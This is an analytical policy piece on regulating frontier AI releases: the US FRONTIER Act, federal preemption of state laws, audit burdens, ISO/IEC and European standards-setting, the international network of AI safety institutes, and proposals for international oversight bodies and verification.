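People on both sides of American politics worry about giving officials power over AI releases. Sacks expects Democrats to create a federal AI department and use its approval power against "disinformation" and dissent. Anthropic's supporters can point to the June restriction, or to a Pentagon decision in March that a federal judge called "Orwellian". The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

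A narrow list of risks offers some protection. Anthropic's framework covers only four risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, so officials couldn't use it to block a model over its political opinions. The FRONTIER Act sets the same threshold of deaths or damage as the state laws. The body Hassabis proposed could expand its role more easily, since it would update its own tests to match the biggest risks.

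The FRONTIER Act also addresses the June restriction more directly than the other designs do. Under the act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. The secretary would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Hassabis's proposal, by contrast, would leave the government's export-control powers in place.

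But a secretary could try to avoid the new procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as any "present or impending" one, and a model can present a foreseeable risk long before a disaster is close. A provisional order could last 45 days with almost no court review, while the June restriction lasted 18. The bill would make an intervention more orderly but could also make it longer. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week would be a simple improvement.

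### Queues and missing expertise

Sacks calls a regulator that tests models before release a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He points out that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Amodei shares part of this concern. In the essay where he recommends an FAA for AI, he also complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

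A queue for AI models would be much easier to manage because there are few of them. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days. One team could review only 12 of the 30 models, so the backlog would grow by 18 a year. Three teams could keep up on average, and five or six could cope when several companies wanted to launch in the same month. A legal deadline would give companies some certainty, as long as Congress paid for enough teams to meet it.

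Hiring those teams would be harder than paying for them. An earlier draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. Half of that budget would pay for 100 specialists if each cost $500,000 a year. But many of the best candidates work for the companies that CAISI tests, often for more money than the government can offer. Burns's removal after four days is also likely to discourage others from giving up shares in an AI company to take a government job.

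Private verifiers can pay more than the government can, which is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act. Khan replies that governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. She suggests that a government team might be quicker to set up and harder to capture. In a mixed system, CAISI could run the tests that need classified information and leave checks of company procedures to private firms.

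### The burden on smaller developers

The Townhall column argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting most companies from its heavier duties. A company needs an annual audit only if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. The rule on verifiers starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

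Audit fees are small for companies of this size. A company that spends $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, so even a $600,000 audit would cost less than 0.2% of its annual AI budget. But staff time and delays could cost much more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry objected to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data.

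Khan calls the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the leading developers. A regulator could lower that barrier by subsidising a company's first assessment and publishing practice versions of the tests. Exempting the company would be riskier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent $9 billion on AI wouldn't need a verifier, however dangerous its model was, though the secretary could still issue an emergency order.

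### Should federal rules override state laws?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about when Congress should override state laws on frontier AI. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal framework, once in place, to replace state rules on the same risks, but would leave states free to legislate on matters such as protecting young people. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, the federal law would override state laws only on the specific tasks it took over.

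The case for a single national system is strongest for reporting requirements, since filing similar reports with three states in different formats adds little safety. The federal government also has access to secret information about weapons that no state has. But state laws are already in effect while Congress is still debating. They also put pressure on Congress, because they give companies that want one national rule a reason to support a federal law.

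The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this part of the bill targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The bill itself is less clear, because it covers laws that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that its existing law doesn't. States would keep their general consumer and criminal laws, and their attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

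In some ways the federal rules would be stricter than the state laws they replaced. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, whereas the state laws generally require a report only if somebody gets hurt. Developers could also be fined up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million.

Timing is a more serious problem. Khan warned in June that OpenAI's plan could leave a period in which state laws no longer applied and the federal system didn't yet work. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Its override of state laws has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. They wouldn't have to hire verifiers until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client, and the government would have six months to write the licensing rules. California's law could lapse a year before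 its federal replacement took effect, at a time when leading companies release new models every few months. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until developers must comply with the federal rule that replaces it.

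## Could the standards be international?

Governments could soon agree on how to test frontier models and report the results. They are much further from agreeing on how much risk is acceptable or who may stop a release. Formal standards bodies are slow, and no international body can block a model's release. But much of the useful work doesn't require a treaty, and a network of government AI institutes has already published shared guidance on testing.

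### How ISO, IEC and the European bodies write standards

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. According to Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, 45 countries take part in it and another 25 observe. Each country sends a delegation and has one vote.

The committee can't choose its own subjects, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out, so a member has to propose one. If enough other members agree, a group of experts writes a draft, the national delegations comment on it, and the experts revise it. A final draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

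Developing an international standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about seven new versions of Fable in 18 months. The committee responsible for a standard can revise it at any time, but usually does so only every five years. Most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company follows them.

One faster route is for an outside organisation to write its own specification and submit it to ISO and IEC for approval. But fewer people scrutinise a document that arrives nearly finished, so a group of companies could get its preferred rules approved more easily.

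Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which adopt some ISO and IEC standards and write others at the European Commission's request. In 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. They will adopt some international AI standards, but the international standards don't cover everything the Act requires. A company that meets an ISO standard could therefore still have more to do in Europe.

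### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Companies can ignore most standards until a government gives them a reason to follow them. The simplest way to do that is to name the standard in a law, which makes it compulsory. The EU usually keeps standards voluntary, but once the Commission has formally accepted a European standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. A company that complies in another way has to prove it.

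Article 55 of the AI Act extends this presumption to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists. Standards from CEN and CENELEC could therefore one day replace parts of the Code without a change in the law.

A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but lets them depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Large customers can also press suppliers to follow a standard by demanding certification. This is less effective for AI, because so many industries use the same models that few customers have much influence over a leading developer.

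### Fifty interviews with standards experts

Oxford researchers Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some write standards at the traditional bodies, some work for competing groups such as industry consortia, and others use standards in government or business. The study focused on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. Its findings about speed and participation probably also apply to safety testing, but its findings about moral disagreement may apply less well.

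The interviewees generally respected ISO and IEC for their careful procedures and broad membership. They also described four problems.

**Few companies adopt the standards.** ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, is one of the exceptions. Industry groups and government institutes publish documents that cover much of the same ground, and many interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification could encourage companies to adopt a standard, but a model's certificate may lose its value as soon as the developer updates it, so certifying the organisation may make more sense.

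**Technical committees are poorly suited to moral questions.** For example, a US rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to apply in the UK. Countries may also disagree about how much risk of a disaster a release standard should accept in exchange for faster medical research.

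**The best-funded participants have the most influence.** One interviewee said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some companies also place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. OpenAI and several other AI companies were largely absent, although OpenAI now says it takes part in SC 42.

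The ISO and IEC process is too slow for frontier AI because it requires consensus, and experts don't yet agree on what fairness means for a model that writes text instead of sorting job applicants. Efforts to include more people have slowed it further, because many newcomers can't attend regularly and new arrivals reopen questions that the group had almost settled.

Roberts and Ziosi consider whether new organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as happened with the internet. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, but AI companies have much less reason to agree on strict safety rules. Roberts and Ziosi also consider whether the traditional bodies could speed up. Doing so would weaken the careful procedures that people trust, and these bodies would still be slower than newer groups.

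Some prefer a division of labour. ISO and IEC would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should manage risk. Government institutes and industry groups would write detailed specifications, which they could update often, for "leading-edge" questions such as how to run the newest tests.

This is sensible, but it shifts much of the power to whoever writes the specifications. If developers dominate the group that writes them, they can make a required test easier without changing the standard. Roberts and Ziosi also found that links between the traditional bodies and the government institutes appeared weak, so somebody would have to build the partnership first.

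### Dividing the work on evaluation and interpretability

Applied to the requirements in earlier sections, the division might look like this:

| Subject | Formal international standard | Specification that specialists update often |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a report must contain, how to record settings and uncertainty, and who counts as independent | Tasks, agent software, token budgets, and scores that should cause concern |
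| Interpretability | Vocabulary, and a duty to report a method's error rates on unseen examples | Which probes or translation tools to use, and how to test them on planted flaws |
| Outside access | How to confirm that the assessor examined the version customers will get | Software that runs the assessor's code without exposing the weights |

More of the work on evaluation than on interpretability is ready to standardise. In 2024, NIST listed shared practices for testing AI among the topics that were both urgent and ready, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. It put interpretability among those that needed more basic science first.

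Sparse autoencoders show the danger of standardizing a method too early. If ISO and IEC had begun a 24-month project to write a standard for them in mid-2024, it would have been published in mid-2026, more than a year after Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority. A rule that developers must report how often their method misses a known flaw would still be useful, because it applies to any method.

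### What other international bodies could do without a treaty

| Design | Who takes part | What it could do without a new treaty | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Publish shared methods and run joint tests | Make a developer hand over a model |
| International consortium | Developers and outside evaluators | Coordinate tests by agreement | Keep an unhappy member from leaving |
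| EU task force | Experts working under the AI Act | Write evaluation standards for the AI Office | Bind developers that avoid the EU market |
| Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Governments | Compare companies' published documents with their promises | Inspect data centres without a government's consent |
| Body that certifies countries | Governments | Assess national laws and publish a list of weak ones | Inspect companies itself |

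**The network of institutes** is the only one of the five that already exists. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the results in February 2026. The members agreed on eight points:

1. An evaluation needs a clear objective.
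2. Others should be able to understand and repeat it.
3. The method should match the aim, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
4. Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Reports should describe each evaluation separately.
6. Policymakers should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Evaluators should report uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
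8. Tests should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

These points are not very controversial, but a government could still write several of them into law. Members had not settled the harder questions of whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability could cause harm, what to prioritise with limited resources, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

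The network published its first guide on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). That was less than eight months after the San Diego meeting, while ISO's shortest track takes 18 months. But the guide leaves out propensity tests, safeguard tests, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results, all of which matter a great deal to a release decision. It also refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

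China isn't a member of the network. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groups of countries. A small group of like-minded countries would be quick and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere, so the paper suggests that it set safety thresholds for its own members. A group that included both the US and China could agree on subjects that build trust, such as incident response plans. A worldwide group would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest and least expert. The paper suggests that it could work on shared interpretability methods, but that field changes so fast that a slow group seems poorly suited to it.

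**An international consortium** of developers and evaluators could coordinate evaluations. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that evaluators duplicate some work, neglect other risks and struggle to share what they learn. If six developers each signed an agreement with each of ten evaluators, they would need 60 agreements. They would need 16 if each developer and evaluator signed one with the consortium instead.

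The consortium could start as soon as its members signed contracts, and could cover companies in many countries. Its main weakness is that developers would belong to the body that coordinates their assessments. They could press it to avoid awkward tests, or leave if it refused. The consortium would therefore work better alongside a law that required developers to be assessed whether or not they were members.

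**An EU task force** would have a regulator to apply its work. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) suggest placing independent researchers within either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both created by the AI Act. Using the Scientific Panel would exclude industry members. The Advisory Forum could include industry experts, and its permanent members include CEN, which would give the task force a link to ISO. The task force would update evaluation standards about once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluation methods and results.

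The standards would aim for tests that measure what they are supposed to measure under test conditions, predict behaviour outside the test, give the same result when repeated, and are easy for another organisation to run on its own equipment. The EU Code now requires the first three. The fourth, which Paskov and colleagues call portability, matters most for international use because a foreign regulator can't check a test that runs only on the developer's computers.

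EU standards could spread if other governments copied them or if companies found it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Paskov and colleagues cite earlier estimates that Europe would have 15–22% of the AI market, which is large enough to give most developers a reason to comply. But a developer could still release a model elsewhere before launching it in Europe. Paskov and colleagues also warn that slow procedures could hold the task force back, and that a standard could make people think the risks are under control when they aren't.

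**An agency modelled on the IAEA** would check whether companies follow the standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building it in stages. National institutes would test models and share results, governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would then monitor whether companies kept to them. It could start by reading what companies publish, and would inspect data centres only in the last stage. It would also help countries benefit from AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

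Critics object that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests can provide evidence of the danger, and that training a frontier model requires huge amounts of equipment and power. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He also points out that 178 countries belong to the IAEA.

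His reply about software is convincing for new training runs but much less so for finished models, because an agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss copied weights and small distilled models.

**A body that certifies countries** would not inspect companies. The political scientist Robert Trager proposed one in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (Trager, 2026, Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether countries do enough to stop money laundering and publicly lists those that don't. Banks then avoid the listed countries for fear of heavy fines. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

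An AI version could require countries to make their developers undergo outside evaluations and to strictly supervise AI-run research. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands, for example, could stop selling its chip-making machines to a country listed as non-compliant, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set up such a body within months.

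The proposal is the most practical way to pressure countries without using a treaty. But a country can pass a strict law and enforce it badly, and the new body couldn't detect this by reading the law. Trager would partly address this with data from cloud companies and information from developers. The bigger difficulty is that the United States has no binding federal rule requiring outside evaluation of models. If the new body required such a rule, its members would have to put the world's leading AI power on their list or make an exception that other countries would also want. Trager expects the United States and China to join if their trading partners do, which seems optimistic given both governments' recent positions.

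### What the US, China and Britain want

The US government opposes new international bodies to oversee AI. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other G20 members not to create any. That month, all the members endorsed a US document called the Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The non-binding principles call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it, and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products. G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting them at a summit in Miami this month.

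The principles also call for governments and companies to work more closely on vetting new technologies, so existing institutes could still do testing. The US has stayed in the network, though NIST said in February that CAISI would use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that American AI governance relies on executive power and company blueprints, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". The standards body that Hassabis proposed is one of those blueprints, and it would also be national.

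In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, open to all countries and provisionally based in Shanghai. China also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which is consistent with its proposal if the organisation coordinates policy without regulating anyone. But China is suspicious of American safety rules. In the week of the endorsement, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the US of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China.

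Britain has the most ambitious plan for the coming year. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
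- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to get agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. UK AISI is supposed to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. These standards will matter more than the four aims, which almost any government could accept. For instance, a commitment to let independent experts check developers means little until it specifies what the experts may see.

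Britain will probably not push for much in Miami. Politico, as summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, expects private talks instead and quotes a senior figure who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". Britain has endorsed the principle of no new AI regulators, so it would be easier for the compact to use existing institutes. Downing Street has already offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

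The United Nations includes countries that the network leaves out. Its General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. However, these meetings are better suited to broad principles than to test methods.

### Accepting another country's tests

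If the network's ten members each tested every new model for 20 business days, one after another, testing each model would take about ten months. Testing at the same time would be faster but would require ten teams of experts, who are scarce. The members could instead accept each other's results, an approach OpenAI favours once capable national institutes exist.

For standards to work internationally, two institutes have to get similar results from the same model. The network's guide recommends always grading answers in the same way, but allows different prompts because evaluators may need them to bring out a model's full ability. The institutes could check whether their results match by separately testing the same older model. If each gave it 60 tasks from the same pool, and one reported a score of 50% and the other 62%, chance could explain the gap. If the gap remained with 600 tasks each,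 they would need to find out what they were doing differently.

A country can also accept another country's evidence without accepting the decision based on it. Japan could use a British test record and still apply a stricter threshold, or repeat only the safeguard tests in Japanese. This would avoid most of the duplicate work without forcing governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

### Sharing results without spreading the danger

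An institute that finds an easy way around a model's safeguards should warn other governments, but a leak could help attackers. AISI summarises the Canadian institute's approach as being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details such as biological test questions and working jailbreaks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, says evaluators should still share enough for others to understand and trust the results.

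A public report can leave out the details of a test, but a foreign regulator may need them to decide whether to rely on it. A smaller group of governments could exchange the details under security agreements. The US has made this harder by classifying both its cyber benchmark and the score that counts as dangerous. Even a close ally can't accept an American result if it isn't allowed to know either.

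### Checking that others comply

Governments will hesitate to restrict their own companies if they can't tell whether rivals are cheating. The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) argues that the US and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks neither China nor the US would agree to international standards. It says China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods, and the US sees no reason to limit its industry through an international agreement when it could do so at home. The obstacle is therefore more political than technical, although *Frontier AI Auditing* judged in January that audits strong enough for such an agreement weren't yet feasible.

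Less intrusive checks may be more acceptable. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. The check could help enforce a limit on training, but it couldn't show whether a finished model is safe.

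### Developers in countries that stay out

A developer could move to a country with weak rules, or already be based in one. Access to a large market gives it some reason to comply with that market's standards, and limits on chip exports can make its next model harder to train. Neither does much to control a model whose weights anyone can already download.

International standards can't provide complete protection, but they can reduce the number of dangerous releases. When a major country joins, the standards cover more of the developers most able to build a dangerous model. Members would also need a shared plan for releases they couldn't prevent, including quick warnings to hospitals, power companies and laboratories.

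### Where to start

The strongest argument for starting nationally is that only governments can force a developer to hand over a model or stop a release, and very few governments would need to act at first. Most of the leading developers are American, so a single US law would cover much of the frontier. Congress could pass it without Chinese consent, see which tests work, and correct mistakes faster than an international committee could. Other countries also have no test results to recognise until some national institutes can test models well.

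The strongest argument for starting internationally is that fear of foreign rivals is a main reason national rules fail. An American company can say that a delay will only help China, and a Chinese company can say that it will only help America. A common minimum would weaken both arguments. If countries wait to agree on one, each will also build its own tests and reporting forms, which companies and officials will resist changing. Governments can begin with a declaration and add pressure later, as they did with the Financial Action Task Force.

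There is a stronger case for starting nationally with legal powers, since no international body is likely to get the power to block a release soon. Test methods seem better suited to international work, because the network already exists and its members can share methods with little effort. Congress could combine the two approaches by telling CAISI to use the network's methods where they are good enough and to consider other members' test results, while leaving each release decision to US authorities.
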